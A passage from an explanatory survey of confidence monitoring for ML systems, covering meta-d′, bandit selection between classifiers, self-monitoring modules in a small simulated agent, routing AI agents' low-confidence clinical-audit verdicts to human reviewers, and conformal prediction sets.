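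The statistic builds on d′, which measures how well an observer tells two categories apart. It is the distance between the average signals from the two categories, in standard deviations. If the categories are equally common and the observer has no bias, a d′ of 2 corresponds to 84% accuracy and a d′ of 1 to 69%. Meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well the observer's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the d′ at which an ideal observer's confidence would separate them equally well. If an observer has a d′ of 2 but a meta-d′ of 1, its confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer who is right 69% of the time.

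Trinh and colleagues' system chooses between two image classifiers as follows:

1. Run both classifiers on 100 labelled images and estimate each one's meta-d′.
2. For each new image, record both classifiers' confidence and their current meta-d′.
3. Use a bandit, an algorithm that learns from rewards which option to choose, to select one classifier's answer.
4. Compare that answer with the true label and update the bandit.
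5. Every 50 images, estimate meta-d′ again from the latest 100.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with four pairs of classifiers, the system was between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the better classifier in each pair after 1,000 images. With one pair, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, it was 0.2 points less accurate than the better classifier after 700 images. An accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 1.6 points over 900 images, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. With two pairs of models that match pictures with text, tested on a mix of photographs and other styles of picture, the gains after 4,000 images were 0.1 and 1.0 points.

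The main comparison is with the better single classifier, so it doesn't show how much meta-d′ contributes. A bandit that used only the two confidences, or a simple average of the two predictions, might have done as well. The system also needs the true label soon after every answer, which rules out many settings where a monitor is most useful.

### Warnings that a system ignores

In these systems, an engineer decides what happens after a warning. An agent that learns by trial and error could instead take the monitor's output as an extra input and learn how to use it. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, tested this with a small agent that looks for food and avoids predators in a simulated world. The agent had three self-monitoring modules. One estimated confidence and surprise, one predicted the agent's future internal states, and one produced a sense of how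 much time had passed.

The agent learned to ignore the modules. With 20 random starting points per condition, it did no better than an agent without them. The confidence output barely varied, with a standard deviation below 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and artificially changing it by 0.5 had almost no effect on the agent's choice of action. According to Xie, the modules only repackaged information the agent already had, and nothing in training forced the agent to use them.

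Xie then built the outputs into the agent's decisions. Low confidence made the agent explore more, surprise triggered communication between its parts, and the predictions of its future states fed directly into its choice of action. The table shows food eaten per death in a harder world, where predators changed their behaviour, some food was poisonous and observations were noisy.

| Agent | Food per death |
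|---|---|
| Modules as optional inputs | 0.90 |
| Modules built into decisions | 1.08 |
| No self-monitoring | 1.03 |
| No self-monitoring, larger network | 1.18 |

The agent did better with the modules built in than with them optional, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06). It did not do clearly better or worse than an agent with no self-monitoring (p = 0.67), and a network of similar size without the modules did at least as well. These experiments therefore don't show that building a monitor's output into decisions is enough to make it useful. They also used an agent with about 38,000 parameters in a simple world, so they are weak evidence about large models.

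### Human reviewers

Sending doubtful cases to people is the most common fallback, and a monitor's quality determines how much work they get. Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, measured this with 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits. In a typical audit, the agent searches a patient's record to decide whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. The system accepts the agent's verdict if its stated confidence is high enough and otherwise sends the case to a clinician. The reliability of the whole system is

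R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of verdicts accepted, a is their accuracy and h is the reviewers' accuracy.

The study assumed that h was 90% rather than measuring it. For each agent, Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to find the highest share of accepted verdicts that met a reliability target with 5 percentage points to spare. They then fixed the threshold and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound was above the target. The table gives results for a target of 76%, and its last column shows the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the agent would still qualify.

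| Agent | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Sent to review | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 0.645 | 41.6% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 creates a third more work for reviewers because its confidence values identify its mistakes less reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro output only five different confidence values, so no threshold was usable except one that sent every case to review. Coarse confidence values also make comparisons at a single target unreliable, because an agent may have to use a much stricter threshold than it needs.

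GLM-5.2, which had the same accuracy as Opus 5, sent only 10.9% of cases to review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%. It failed to qualify because the lower bound on its reliability was 72.5%, below the target. This was common when the threshold had no safety margin. Across a range of targets, only 46% of the policies chosen without a margin qualified on new cases, compared with 95% of those chosen with one.

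The assumed reviewer accuracy, h, limits what the results can show. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and the verdicts the system accepts are less accurate than that, the system can't exceed 90% reliability. The cases sent to review are also likely to be harder than average, so a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases may be too high a value for h.

Workload can also change suddenly. In Weiss and Tonella's experiment with digits, the softmax monitor rejected about 12% of clean images but 52% of corrupted ones at the same threshold. For a team that receives 1,000 images a day, reviews would rise from about 120 to 520 if all the images were corrupted. If the team can handle only 120, the cost-based threshold no longer applies. The best it can do is review the most doubtful cases first, so the monitor's ranking matters more than its calibration.

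The information shown to reviewers may also affect their decisions. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial in which people used prediction sets to help them do tasks. People given conformal sets were more accurate than those given fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee. This is good evidence that varying the size of the set helps, but it doesn't show that a set is better than a calibrated probability.

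*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that how a person should best use a prediction set is not well defined. A set may show more clearly than a single answer that several labels fit the evidence, and an expert may know something the model doesn't. But a set can leave out a label that is probable enough to matter. Suppose a doctor should treat a patient whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 10%, but the conformal threshold admits only labels with a probability of at least 30%. If the model correctly gives pneumonia a probability of 25%, the set leaves it out, and a doctor who reads the set as a complete list of possibilities will send the patient home untreated.
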